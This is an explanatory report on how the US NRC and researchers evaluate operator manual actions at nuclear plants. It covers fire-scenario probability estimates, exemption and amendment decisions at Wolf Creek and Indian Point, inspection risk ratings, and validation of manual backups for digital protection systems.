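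Most of these methods come from work on control rooms. Lindeman, Cooper and colleagues note in *Summary of Joint EPRI/NRC-RES Main Control Room Abandonment Research Project* (2016) that almost all methods assume operators make their decisions and take most of their actions in the control room. Operator manual actions only partly fit this assumption, because the crew usually decides in the control room but someone else acts elsewhere.

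### Korean estimates for manual actions

South Korean researchers have begun to calculate probabilities for manual actions that plants first justified by the deterministic approach of NUREG-1852. *A Study on Quantification of Operator Manual Action for Fire PSA* (Choi, Kang and Jung, 2023) reports that the country's plants had selected these actions to deal with several spurious operations at once. The researchers found that their existing method for fires needed additions to cover the actions, such as an allowance for breathing apparatus outside the control room and detailed timelines for fires that force the crew to leave it.

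*Case Study about Operator Manual Action Quantification for Fire PSA* (Choi, Kang and Jung, 2024) calculates the probability of failure for one reactive action. In the scenario, a fire starts the containment spray pumps, which drain a water tank. The crew cannot stop the pumps from the control room, so someone has to open their circuit breakers in the switchgear room.

| | Fire outside the control room | Fire inside the control room |
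|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Crew recognizes the signal | Minute 18 | Minute 20 |
| Time left | 42 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Opening the breakers | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Putting on breathing apparatus | None | 5 minutes |
| Left for diagnosis | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Probability of failed diagnosis | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| Probability of failed execution | 0.4% | 1.0% |
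| Total probability of failure | 2.5% | 19.9% |

Both totals are well above the 1 percent in the NRC's example. With the fire inside the control room, the action would also fail a factor-of-2 test, since opening the breakers and putting on the apparatus take 25 minutes and only 40 are available. With the fire outside, it would pass only if diagnosis took no more than a minute. The probabilities also show that most of the risk lies in diagnosis, so training operators to open the breakers faster would do little to reduce it unless the crew used the saved minutes to diagnose the problem.

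The probability for a fire inside the control room is eight times as high because of how the researchers rated the displays, procedures and training, not because of the shorter time. Before they adjusted for these ratings, the probability of failed diagnosis was lower for that fire, at 3.8 percent compared with 6.4 percent, apparently because they assumed that an adviser to the shift would be absent in the other case. They then multiplied the 3.8 percent by 5 and the 6.4 percent by 0.33. The result therefore depends heavily on a few ratings. For the fire inside the control room, for example, they lowered the training rating from medium to low because crews seldom practice a fire and another emergency together. The 20 minutes for opening the breakers also came from operators' opinions, and earlier evidence suggests that such estimates tend to be too short.

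Choi and colleagues argue that a probability can also be used to show reliability under NUREG-1852, because it is hard to prove that there is enough extra time to cover broken equipment, conditions nobody can simulate and differences between people. They have a point, since a pass-or-fail result would not show the eightfold difference or its causes. However, the same unknowns affect the ratings, and therefore the probability. NUREG-1852 also sets no acceptable failure rate, so a regulator would still have to decide whether 2.5 percent is low enough.

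### Predicting how long an action will take

In *ATIM*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts how long an operator in a digital control room will take, based on how many items on the screen compete for attention, how similar their names are, and how far the cursor has to move. The model adds up the time for searching, thinking, moving and interacting with the screen. They fitted it separately to students and experienced operators, who checked plant readings against written procedures.

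On data the researchers had held back, the model's average error was 3.17 seconds and its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual times, so it accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation. The model could help a designer compare two screens, but a safety case depends on the slowest crews. The researchers fitted the model only to successful trials and removed extreme times, to exclude interruptions and recording errors. In a real plant, the margin has to cover delays such as interruptions.

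*InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework from the same laboratory, deals with slow performances more directly. It flags procedure steps in which operators often make errors and steps that sometimes take unusually long. The slow steps would be good places to look for the causes of a wide σ. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* examines the shape of the distribution by comparing 13 statistical distributions with the times that students and professional operators needed for basic tasks on a simplified simulator.

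All three studies concern tasks at a screen or simulator. To predict the time for a manual action in the same way, researchers would need measurements of people finding a ladder, walking through a plant in a mask and turning a stiff handwheel. Plants already collect some of these measurements when they time demonstrations.

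## How the regulator approves and inspects manual actions

Where III.G.2 applies, a licensee needs the NRC's approval to rely on a manual action, even if it has shown that the action is feasible and reliable. The NRC considers the fire protection in the area as well as the timing. In 2005 it tried to replace most of these approvals with a general rule.

### The rule that neither side wanted

By 2003 the NRC knew that many plants were using manual actions without exemptions. Reviewing an exemption request for each action would have taken a lot of work, so in June 2003 the NRC's staff recommended changing III.G.2. The commissioners who head the agency voted on the plan that September, according to the NRC's *Related Documents About Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*. The agency published the proposed rule on March 7, 2005.

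The rule would have let a licensee use a feasible and reliable manual action in place of a fire barrier or 20 feet of clear space. To preserve defense in depth, the NRC would also have required detectors and an automatic suppression system in the fire area.

The NRC received about 80 comments from 14 individuals and organizations. The industry objected to the factor of 2 and to the suppression systems, which it said would be expensive and would not clearly improve safety. Plants without these systems would still have to request exemptions. Some companies also argued that NRC guidance already allowed manual actions, so the rule would impose a new requirement on existing plants. Public-interest groups wanted the NRC to keep the existing rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service supported withdrawing the proposal.

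On March 6, 2006, the NRC withdrew its proposed rule on operator manual actions because it no longer expected the rule to reduce exemption requests. The agency did not conclude that manual actions were unsafe.

III.G.2 requires detectors and automatic suppression even with a 1-hour barrier. Dropping suppression systems from the manual-action rule would have met the industry's complaint, but it would have given an operator's manual action more credit than a tested barrier.

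### What replaced the rule

The NRC returned to the wording of III.G.2, which it said "cannot be reasonably interpreted to permit reliance upon operator manual actions" in place of the listed protections. In June 2006 it sent licensees Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-10, which repeated this position and explained how to comply.

The NRC also set a date for ending its leniency. Since March 1998 it had refrained from penalizing many violations involving fire-damaged circuits, as long as the licensee accepted the violation, took prompt temporary measures and corrected the problem in a reasonable time. This policy covered the vast majority of manual actions. The NRC now gave licensees six months to start correcting violations and three years, until March 2009, to finish. Plants moving to a different fire standard, NFPA 805, could follow their transition schedules instead.

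In the meantime, a plant could use a manual action as a temporary measure if the action met the criteria in the inspection procedure. An action could therefore be acceptable for three years but not as a permanent solution, because a serious fire is unlikely in any three-year period and the plant would otherwise have had no protection at all while it made its corrections.

NUREG-1852, published in October 2007, is a guide for the staff who review requests to use manual actions. A licensee whose action meets all the guide's criteria still violates III.G.2 unless it has installed one of the protections listed there or obtained approval to do without one.

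### The routes open to a licensee

| Route | What the licensee does | How it treats manual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the III.G.2 protection | Protects one train with a barrier, or with distance, detectors and suppression | Operators may still use them on the unprotected train |
| Provide a separate means of shutdown under III.G.3 | Makes shutdown independent of the fire area | Allowed under set conditions |
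| Request an exemption | Asks the NRC to waive part of Appendix R | The NRC judges each action together with the area's other fire protection |
| Request a license amendment | Asks the NRC to change the fire program that the license refers to | Much the same review as for an exemption |
| Move to NFPA 805 | Adopts a fire program based partly on calculated risk | The licensee has to evaluate the added risk of relying on them |

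Older plants that Appendix R covers directly request exemptions, while newer plants request license amendments. The NRC may grant an exemption if it is lawful, poses no undue risk to the public, is consistent with national security, and is justified by special circumstances. Licensees usually have to argue that they can achieve the rule's purpose another way. In earlier approvals, the NRC considered how much combustible material was in the area, whether the area had detectors and automatic suppression, how well the plant could fight fires by hand, and how much time operators had.

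NFPA 805 is a National Fire Protection Association standard that the NRC accepts as an alternative to Appendix R. Its term for most manual actions outside the control room is "recovery actions." The licensee has to show how much risk such an action adds compared with protecting the equipment, and that risk depends on how likely the action is to fail. An action that is rarely needed may be acceptable even if crews would sometimes fail at it. Under section III.G.2 of Appendix R, however, the lack of a listed protection is a violation no matter how rarely the action would be needed.

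A plant that takes this route has to move its whole fire program to NFPA 805, a large step for a licensee with only a few doubtful actions. Entergy, which owned the Indian Point plant in New York, did so at its Palisades plant in Michigan. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2015) contains the NRC's draft of the license amendment.

### An approval at Wolf Creek

The Wolf Creek plant sought a license amendment. Its license commitment allowed "diverse means" of reaching safe shutdown, and the company interpreted this as any reasonable means, including operating valves and breakers by hand. NRC inspectors disagreed in 2005 and cited the plant for using manual actions in place of physical protection. The company denied the violation. The NRC rejected the denial in July 2006 but agreed not to penalize the plant if it corrected the problem by March 2009.

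Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation describes four steps it then took:

1. It analyzed the electrical circuits to see whether fire could really cause each failure. This eliminated no actions.
2. It calculated how the reactor would respond to each failure. This showed that some actions were unnecessary.
3. It changed the plant where the cost was reasonable, by rerouting cables, moving instruments, adding fire barriers and creating a new fire area.
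4. It evaluated the remaining actions using NUREG-1852.

This order is sensible because it leaves people only the tasks that remain after analysis and engineering. However, cost determined where the engineering stopped. In the lower cable spreading room, for example, the company considered it impractical to wrap the crowded cables and too expensive to reroute them.

That room has the tightest of the Wolf Creek timelines described earlier. The time required is 29 minutes, plus 13 for uncertainty, which leaves a margin of 8 minutes out of the 50 available. One operator opens the circuit breaker and closes the air valve, and the company judged both actions feasible and reliable.

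The 13 minutes consist of 2 for communicating with the control room, 3 for doors that need a key, 2 for entering the radiation area, 3 for difficulty with the ladder, and 3 for differences between people. The shift assigns the operator to these actions before the watch begins and gives that operator no control-room, fire brigade, security or emergency-planning duties. The operator carries a radio, a flashlight, a master key and a tool for cutting locking tabs.

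The company timed several operators, which is better than timing only one. But it allowed the same 3 minutes for differences between operators in the cable chase, where the work takes 6 minutes, and in the auxiliary building corridor, where it takes 27. Operators' times would probably differ more over a longer task. The company inferred the 7 minutes for diagnosis from the structure of the procedure and from watching crews in fire drills, not from the same timed exercise.

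The case also depended on the room, which has smoke detectors and automatic sprinklers. Apart from any work done there, the only notable sources of ignition are two electric heaters. One is 6 inches from a stack of trays that hold cables for the letdown and spray valves. Those trays are below the base of the heater, and steel covers protect the top two trays in the stack. The company concluded that a credible fire in the room would not cause the failures that require the manual actions.

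The company applied for the amendment on March 4, 2009, and the NRC approved it in December 2010. *Changes to License Condition 2.C(5)* (Garrett, 2010), a letter written shortly before the approval, set out the license wording, which let the plant change its fire program without NRC approval if the change would not harm the plant's ability to shut down safely. Many licensees had used similar wording to justify unapproved manual actions.

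Wolf Creek's evaluation now sets narrower limits. The company needs prior approval to add an action for equipment that is "required" for shutdown, or to reduce the time left over for such an action by more than 10 percent. Other equipment is only "important" to shutdown, meaning that its failure could interfere with shutdown even though the plant does not rely on it. The company can add or change actions for this equipment without approval if its own analysis shows that they are feasible and reliable under NUREG-1852.

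All the equipment involved in the two actions in the lower cable spreading room belongs to the "important" group. For such equipment, the licensee now checks its own work against NUREG-1852, so an error might go unnoticed until an inspection.

The conditions that support a manual action can change after approval. At Wolf Creek, fixed emergency lights with 8-hour batteries had lit the routes and equipment, but in August 2023 the NRC approved a later amendment that let the plant use hard-hat lamps instead in most places. According to the NRC's *Revisions to Safety Evaluation Related to Amendment 237* (2024), its staff had to ask whether the company had updated its evaluation of each area, because the evaluation did not appear to account for the new lamps.

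The NRC also wrote, incorrectly, that emergency diesel generators would power the fixed lights if normal power failed. The lights depend on their batteries. When the company pointed this out after the approval, the NRC corrected the text and relied on the company's analysis, which showed that operators would finish well before the batteries ran down. The mistake did not change the outcome, but it shows that a reviewer who works from documents can misunderstand the equipment an action depends on.

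### The refusals at Indian Point

Entergy applied for exemptions for Indian Point on March 6, 2009, the day the NRC's leniency was due to end. After three rounds of questions, the NRC refused most of them in February 2012. It rejected manual actions in 24 of 30 fire zones (subdivisions of fire areas) at Unit 2 and 18 of 20 at Unit 3, according to the NRC's *NRC Completes Review of Fire Protection Exemption Requests at Indian Point*.

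The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2; Exemption* (2012) gives the reasons for each zone at that unit. These three decisions show how differently the NRC treated time:

| Action | Time required | Time available | Protection in the zone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a feedwater pump | 82 minutes | Control room can cool the reactor another way meanwhile | Detectors, no suppression | Approved |
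| Give the charging pumps another source of water | 78 minutes | 75 minutes | Neither | Refused |
| Switch instruments to another power supply | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | Detectors, no suppression | Refused |

The charging-pump action would have taken 78 minutes, 3 minutes longer than the time available. An operator would have to enter the fire area to open a valve, so Entergy allowed 60 minutes for the fire brigade to finish and the smoke to clear. Diagnosis would take 14 minutes during that hour, and the work would take 18 minutes after it. Without the wait, the action would take 32 minutes, well within the time available. Moving the work out of the fire area would have saved far more time than the few minutes a faster crew could have saved.

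The feedwater action also begins with an hour's wait, but the NRC approved it because operators in the control room can follow an emergency procedure to remove the reactor's heat in the meantime. The zone has detectors throughout and little combustible material, and the NRC had already granted it an exemption in 1984. A delay would matter least for this action, although its time of 82 minutes is the longest of the three.

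The refusal of the instrument action is the most surprising, because operators would have had four times as long as they needed, twice the margin that the 2004 panel recommended. The NRC said that the time was insufficient "considering the lack of fire suppression." It reasoned that without suppression, a fire might burn long enough to damage both trains or keep operators out. It also assumed that nothing separated the two trains, because Entergy had not supplied the distances between them.

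The NRC's concern is reasonable, but the agency did not say how much time would have been enough, so other licensees could learn little from the figure. Its more specific reason for being strict about actions needed within about 30 minutes was that Entergy's operators would wait for equipment to malfunction rather than act on a fire alarm alone. In a zone without detectors, they might mistake the malfunction for an ordinary electrical fault and lose time investigating it. This argument is strong for the zone where the charging-pump action failed, but weaker for the instrument action, whose zone has detectors.

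Before any allowance for uncertainty, Wolf Creek's cable-room actions had 21 minutes to spare and Indian Point's instrument action had 22.5, a much larger margin relative to the time required. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that Wolf Creek's room has automatic sprinklers. The decisions suggest that automatic fire suppression, which the industry had resisted as a condition in 2005, still mattered in individual reviews, although the NRC did not always insist on it, as the approved feedwater action shows.

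The NRC said it had no immediate safety concern at Indian Point, because the plant had a fire brigade and had posted people to watch the affected areas. It gave Entergy 30 days to explain how it would comply.

Other plants had more success obtaining exemptions. In July 2012, the NRC published one for a Connecticut reactor but accidentally left out several manual actions, which it added in *Millstone Power Station, Unit 2; Exemption* (2012).

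### Inspecting the actions and rating failures

The NRC can still examine a manual action after approving it. Its inspectors review a plant's fire protection every three years, and since March 2003 their procedure has included criteria for manual actions. One of these inspections led to the dispute at Wolf Creek.

When inspectors find a problem, they rate it by how much it increases the yearly frequency of core damage. The NRC's *Technical Basis Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), in effect since May 18, 2026, uses these colors:

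| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Rating |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Green |
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 but less than 1 in 100,000 | White |
| At least 1 in 100,000 but less than 1 in 10,000 | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Red |

Suppose a fire that requires a certain manual action occurs once in 10,000 years, as the boiling-water reactor owners estimated for a typical area, and that core damage always follows if the crew fails at the action. A missing tool raises the crew's chance of failure from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the tool is missing all year, the frequency of core damage rises by 4 in 1,000,000 per year, which is White. If staff replace it after 36 days, the average increase over the year is about a tenth as large, which is Green. If the missing tool made failure certain all year, the increase would be just under 1 in 10,000 per year, which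 is Yellow.

The rating depends on how long the problem lasted and how likely a fire was, as well as how badly the crew would have done, so a Green rating does not mean that the action would have worked.

Inspectors begin with questions that screen out minor problems, so they do not always have to calculate the increase in risk. For example, if emergency lights are broken but operators have other adequate lighting, the NRC considers the action still feasible and the added risk minimal. A problem that affects only cold shutdown is Green, because the plant can still reach hot shutdown.

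Under the questions, a problem also counts as minor if it affects equipment that is "important" to shutdown but not "required" for it. The NRC's reason is that such equipment matters later in a fire, after people have tried to put it out. That reasoning fits some actions less well, such as closing the letdown valves at Wolf Creek, which are only "important" but which operators have 50 minutes to close. If inspectors applied the question literally, they could dismiss a fault in one of the plant's actions with the least time available.

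Problems that remain go to a simplified calculation and, if necessary, a detailed one. The simplified calculation generally leaves out human error and spurious operations, which are the main concerns with a manual action, so analysts who want to include them have to use the detailed method. If the licensee has its own fire risk analysis, inspectors can use it to rate a problem Green, but an NRC risk analyst has to agree.

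The NRC admits that rating shutdown arrangements takes considerable judgment. Inspectors can compare a sprinkler system with the code it was built to, but they rarely have such a standard for a procedure or a proposed way of shutting down. Reviewers have the same difficulty when they decide whether a margin is large enough.

### Objections to replacing barriers with people

New York's attorney general petitioned the NRC about Indian Point, arguing that NRC rules do not authorize manual actions as a way to protect a redundant system from fire. According to the NRC's summary, the attorney general also complained that two fire-barrier materials, Thermo-Lag and Hemyc, had not lasted as long in tests as they were rated to, and that the NRC had not pursued the problem or penalized the plant firmly enough.

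The legal argument is correct about III.G.2, and the NRC agrees with it. But a separate rule lets the NRC grant exemptions, so it can approve something that III.G.2 does not allow.

The safety argument is stronger. A sound barrier protects a cable before anyone knows there is a fire. At Indian Point, operators would have acted only after equipment had begun to fail, so a wrong diagnosis could have used up the time available before anyone left the control room. The failed barrier tests are a reason to repair or replace the barrier, but they do not make the operator more reliable.

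The NRC accepts much of the critics' argument. It wrote in 2005 that people are not nearly as reliable as a 3-hour barrier. It disagrees with the critics about whether detectors, sprinklers and a fire brigade can make up the difference. The answer depends on the room, which is a reason to judge each case separately. The refusals at Indian Point also show that the NRC did not simply approve what plants were already doing.

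The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because inspectors began finding unapproved actions in 2000 and the NRC did not decide on those at Indian Point until 2012. Temporary measures such as fire watches reduced the risk, but they relied on people, as manual actions do.

EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, from a watchdog group's website, criticizes the treatment of 47 reactors that were moving to NFPA 805. It quotes an explanation that there was "no reason to go and reinspect things like operator manual actions" where the NRC already believed the plant was not in compliance. But a plant might depend on a manual action for years before completing the move, and another inspection could show whether the action still worked. Reinspection would be unnecessary if its only purpose were to find violations, since inspectors would find the same one again.

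### The 2025 order to rewrite NRC rules

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, prompted a broad rewrite of the NRC's regulations. The agency prioritized work under the order, listing it in a notice on its *Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* page among the activities that would continue during a government shutdown. On the same page, the NRC still stated that it may permit manual actions during or after a fire.

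The order had not removed the existing fire rules by the summer of 2026. The inspection guidance that took effect in May still distinguishes plants that follow Appendix R from those that follow NFPA 805, and Appendix R was still in the federal regulations in August. It is unclear whether any rule issued since then changes III.G.2. Unless one does, a plant still needs an exemption or an amendment, or has to move to NFPA 805, to use a manual action in place of a listed protection.

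## Manual actions credited outside fire protection

Plants also rely on operators to replace or back up automatic systems for reasons unrelated to fire. The NRC also evaluates whether these actions are feasible and reliable, but its reviewers use different guidance, some of it older than NUREG-1852.

### Replacing an automatic action with a person

In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (October 1997), the NRC warned that a growing number of licensees were relying on operators instead of the automatic equipment in the original design, or were changing the time operators had to respond. The notice describes two cases.

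At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the change affected the response to a pipe break. Emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs low, the plant has to switch to recirculating water that has already been through the reactor. The NRC had approved an arrangement in which some valves moved automatically and operators performed more than 10 steps, starting at a low-level alarm on the tank. In March 1996 the licensee changed its emergency procedures. The new procedures gave operators less time to respond and in some cases interrupted the flow of water to the core. The licensee assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to respond after a small break.

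The NRC found in April 1997 that the licensee had too little evidence for the shorter time in the worst case, when a valve between the tank and one set of pumps failed to close automatically. The procedures included extra steps for dealing with the open valve, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure, so the crews who tested the new timing never performed them. The licensee also made no allowance for plausible mistakes.

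At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the problem was the time available. A test in November 1995 showed that an emergency intake line, built to survive an earthquake, could not deliver enough river water to the cooling pumps. The licensee decided that operators would shut off less important users of the water. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last at least an hour after one, and the river would not fall to its low level during that hour. The NRC took enforcement action because it had never reviewed either the reliance on the canal or the operator actions. Timing a crew would not have revealed this weakness, because even a fast crew would have been too late if the canal had collapsed at once.

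The NRC allowed licensees to replace some automatic actions with manual ones, but its guidance at the time was that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection." It expected most substitutions to be temporary, until the licensee repaired the automatic system. It did not object to extra manual steps in a post-accident sampling system, because a mistake there would barely affect safety.

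The notice lists nine topics that NRC reviewers typically consider. Most of them, such as routes, training, procedures and instruments, reappeared ten years later in the fire criteria. Reviewers also consider how long operators would need to recover from a plausible error and how much the action matters to risk, and the NRC later developed both ideas further.

### Minimum times in ANSI/ANS-58.8

For response times, the 1997 notice refers to ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). A General Electric conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, explains that the 1984 edition was for the early stages of design. Designers had no crew to time at that stage, so they used the standard's simple timing rules to decide whether operators could start a safety system or the plant needed automatic equipment.

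An earlier edition, quoted in the GlobalSpec standards catalog, explains that its intervals are the minimum times a plant's design must provide before a licensee can credit an action. They are not estimates of how long operators take, and the edition warns against using them for procedures or training. Suppose the rules assign 10 minutes to an action that a practiced crew can finish in 4. If the plant's design leaves only 8 minutes, the licensee cannot credit the action, even though the crew could finish in time. Under NUREG-1852, the licensee could time the crew and argue that the remaining 4 minutes are enough margin.

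The 1984 edition also allows operators to perform a safety-related action only if a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. If turning one wrong switch could do that, more time would not make the action acceptable.

According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency began work on a time standard for operator actions in 1978, when some plants still depended on operators to switch to recirculation by hand. In 1995 its staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against this because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC had a similar reason for not using the standard to set the time margin for fires.

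The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), has a broader purpose. It covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. Adding validation and tracking brings the standard closer to the NRC's approach, in which a calculated time is only a starting point.

### Matching the review to the risk

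The NRC cannot examine every changed action in depth, so its *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) helps reviewers decide how closely to look at each one. The 2007 revision, published a month before NUREG-1852, applies to new actions, to changes in how operators perform existing ones, and to changes that make an action harder, for example by leaving less time for it.

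If the licensee supplies a risk analysis, the review has four steps:

1. Calculate how much the whole change, including any new equipment, raises the frequency of core damage.
2. Calculate how much the human action matters by itself.
3. Consider what the numbers leave out, such as the design of the displays, and move the action up or down one level if necessary.
4. Combine the results and choose a level of review.

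The second step is necessary because new equipment can hide the risk of a new task. If a licensee installs a better pump and also gives operators a difficult task, the total risk may fall even though the task itself adds risk.

Analysts measure an action's importance in two ways. Risk achievement worth is the frequency of core damage if operators always fail at the action, divided by the normal frequency. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the normal frequency that comes from accidents in which they fail at it.

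Suppose a plant needs a certain action once in 1,000 years, core damage follows whenever operators fail, and all other causes together produce core damage once in 100,000 years. The result depends on how often the licensee thinks operators would fail:

| Assumed chance of failure | Core damage frequency per year | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in 100,000 | 51 | 50% |
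| 0.1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 92 | 9% |

If a licensee underestimates the chance that its operators will fail at an action, the action looks less important by the Fussell-Vesely measure but more important by risk achievement worth. The NRC uses whichever measure gives the higher level of review, so the underestimate is less likely to lead to an easier review.

Level I, the most detailed review, is roughly for actions that would bring the core damage frequency to 1 in 10,000 per year or more if they were certain to fail. The action in the example is far above that threshold. Level II begins at about 1 in 100,000 per year. In Level III, the NRC usually just confirms that the risk is low. The NRC generally does not want actions with a Level I risk, but acknowledges that plants already have some, including the switch to recirculation that caused the trouble at Salem.

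For temporary changes, analysts multiply the added risk by the time the change will last, which can give odd results. An increase in core damage risk of 1 in 1,000 per year would be in the highest risk region if it were permanent, but over four hours it adds less than 5 in 10 million to the probability of core damage, which is in the lowest region. The NRC points out that a strict reading of the method could allow large increases for short periods.

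A Level I review uses most of NUREG-0711, the NRC's model for reviewing how a plant's design accounts for the people who run it. According to *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025), NUREG-0711 has twelve elements, from planning to monitoring performance after the plant starts up. The tenth, verification and validation, includes testing equipment, software, procedures, training and staff together. Such a test could reveal that a crew loses several minutes going from an alarm to the procedure for it, even if separate checks had shown that the alarm is readable, the procedure is correct and the operators know it.

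### When one software fault disables every channel

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling when measurements pass set limits. In a digital system, the redundant channels often run copies of the same software, so conditions that trigger a hidden defect in one channel may trigger it in all of them at once. The NRC calls this a common-cause failure.

Walls and distance can protect one train from a fire, but not from a software defect, because every copy of the software has it. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains that nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail, except in a few fairly simple designs. A defect can stop the system from acting when it should, or make it act when it should not.

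The NRC's current policy dates from May 2023 and has four points:

1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough layers of protection, and enough variety among them, to cope with a shared fault. The effort should match the risk.
2. It must analyze each such fault, using realistic assumptions, a risk analysis, or both.
3. It must show that the fault can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that the risk is small. If the risk is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant needs a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This can be automatic or manual.
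4. The control room must have separate displays and controls with which operators can start the most important safety functions by hand, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

The 2023 policy gives more weight to risk than the 1993 policy it replaced. An applicant may now leave out a second automatic system by showing that the risk from the fault is small enough. One test assumes that the fault is certain to happen. The NRC does not consider the fault significant if this assumption raises the core damage frequency by less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material by less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

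The NRC considers shared software faults too unlikely to include among the accidents a plant must be designed for, so applicants may use realistic temperatures, pressures and power levels to calculate the plant's response and the time available for manual action. Realistic calculations have little hidden margin, unlike the pessimistic ones common in fire cases, so the extra time beyond what the action requires has to cover more of the uncertainty.

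### The four phases of Appendix 18-A

An applicant that chooses a manual backup has to show that the action is feasible and reliable. The method comes from Appendix 18-A of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review applications. The NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) put the appendix into effect in May 2014, for digital systems only. In December 2016 the NRC replaced it with *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016), an attachment to Chapter 18 of the plan that covers credited manual actions of any kind at existing and new reactors. The 2024 guidance on software faults still refers to the appendix by its old name in one place.

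**Analysis.** The applicant gets the time available from its accident analysis. It then divides the manual action into small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure or starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes. The estimates can come from interviews, experience at other plants, mockups, computer models of human behavior, or a panel of experts. The NRC cites the panel described in NUREG-1852 as an example. The applicant can also use ANSI/ANS-58.8 to divide up the action, but the NRC warns that the standard's time intervals came from older analog controls and may be wrong for digital ones.

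The estimate can include only the smallest crew the plant's license allows, plus any extra staff who can arrive in time. It must also exclude alarms and controls that the accident would disable.

The applicant then adds a margin and justifies it. One method the NRC accepts is to find the plausible operator error that would take longest to correct, and use that time as the margin. Suppose operators need 8 minutes to recognize that the protection system has failed and start two pumps. Pressing the wrong switch would take 1 minute to correct, and following the wrong procedure would take 5. The margin is then 5 minutes, which brings the total to 13. Doubling the original 8 minutes, as the 2004 fire panel recommended, would bring it to 16.

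A margin based on errors does not automatically grow with the length of the task, which fits the fire panel's individual estimates better than doubling does. But it covers only one error and does not account for crews that are slow without making any.

In **preliminary validation**, people who did not carry out the analysis check it, because those who did may not notice its unstated assumptions. This group should include operators, equipment experts and human factors specialists, and they might walk through the action at a mockup or try it on a partial simulator. The NRC recommends this phase for new reactor designs and complex modifications, because a full test usually happens only shortly before the plant starts up, when changing the design is expensive. If the action looks too slow, the applicant should consider automating it.

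The NRC can approve an application after this phase if its reviewers have high confidence that operators will act correctly and in time. The applicant must then pass the full test as a condition of its license. This is a reasonable way to avoid building a control room before knowing whether the NRC will accept the design. But the decision then rests on estimates, and by the time of the full test, both the applicant and the NRC would have strong reasons to want a pass.

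**Integrated system validation.** Crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that matches the plant. The tests should include a range of software faults and display failures, so that crews do not prepare for only one. If part of the action takes place outside the control room, operators perform it on the real equipment or an accurate copy. An operating plant has to test all its crews. The result must meet two conditions:

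- The crews' average time is no longer than the time required in the analysis.
- Each crew's time, plus the margin, is less than the time available.

The five imaginary crews from the earlier example need 22, 23, 24, 26 and 33 minutes. Suppose the analysis estimated 26 minutes and a margin of 5, and 35 minutes are available. The crews meet the first condition because their average is 25.6 minutes. But the action fails because the slowest crew needs 38 minutes with the margin. Under NUREG-1852, the action would have passed if the licensee had happened to select the 24-minute crew, which needs 29 minutes with the margin.

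Testing every crew gives better evidence. It is close to what the Project On Government Oversight wanted for fires, where the NRC thought it might be impractical. The two cases may differ mainly in convenience, because control-room crews train regularly on a simulator, whereas a fire demonstration sends people all over a working plant.

For long-term monitoring, the licensee does not have to repeat the full test, but it must track whether operators can still perform the action. It must also protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. The NRC wants plant designers to be trained on how the action and the equipment depend on each other, since an engineer who moves a display might not know that a safety case relies on it. The licensee keeps its monitoring records for inspectors but does not have to send them to the NRC.

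### More scrutiny when time is short

The NRC sets no amount of time that exempts an action from evaluation, but it looks more closely at complex situations and at actions with little time to spare, such as those with less than 30 minutes between the time available and the time required. The applicant should then use at least two methods in the preliminary validation, so that an error in one is likely to make their results disagree. In the two-pump example, if 20 minutes were available, the 8-minute action would leave 12 minutes and get this closer review, even though the action and its margin would fit in the time available.

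British inspectors also use a figure of 30 minutes, but for a different purpose. According to *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, engineers should design safety systems so that the plant does not depend on operators for about the first 30 minutes after the first indication that it needs protection. If operators have 25 minutes for an action that takes 5, the British guidance favors automatic equipment, because the plant would depend on operators within the first 30 minutes. Under the American figure, having 20 minutes left over only means that more evidence is needed. The British figure is not an absolute limit, since the guide also discusses operator actions within the 30 minutes.

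### Why the backup needs its own displays and controls

If a software fault freezes the pressure reading in every channel at a normal value, the protection system will not respond when the pressure rises past the limit. If the control-room display gets its reading from the same software, the operators will also see a normal pressure. They will have no reason to act before the time available runs out, however quickly they responded in the simulator.

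Controls can fail in the same way. If a manual switch sends its signal through the faulty software, the pump may not start when an operator turns the switch. The NRC therefore suggests connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment the fault could affect, so that their signals reach the pump or valve without passing through that equipment.

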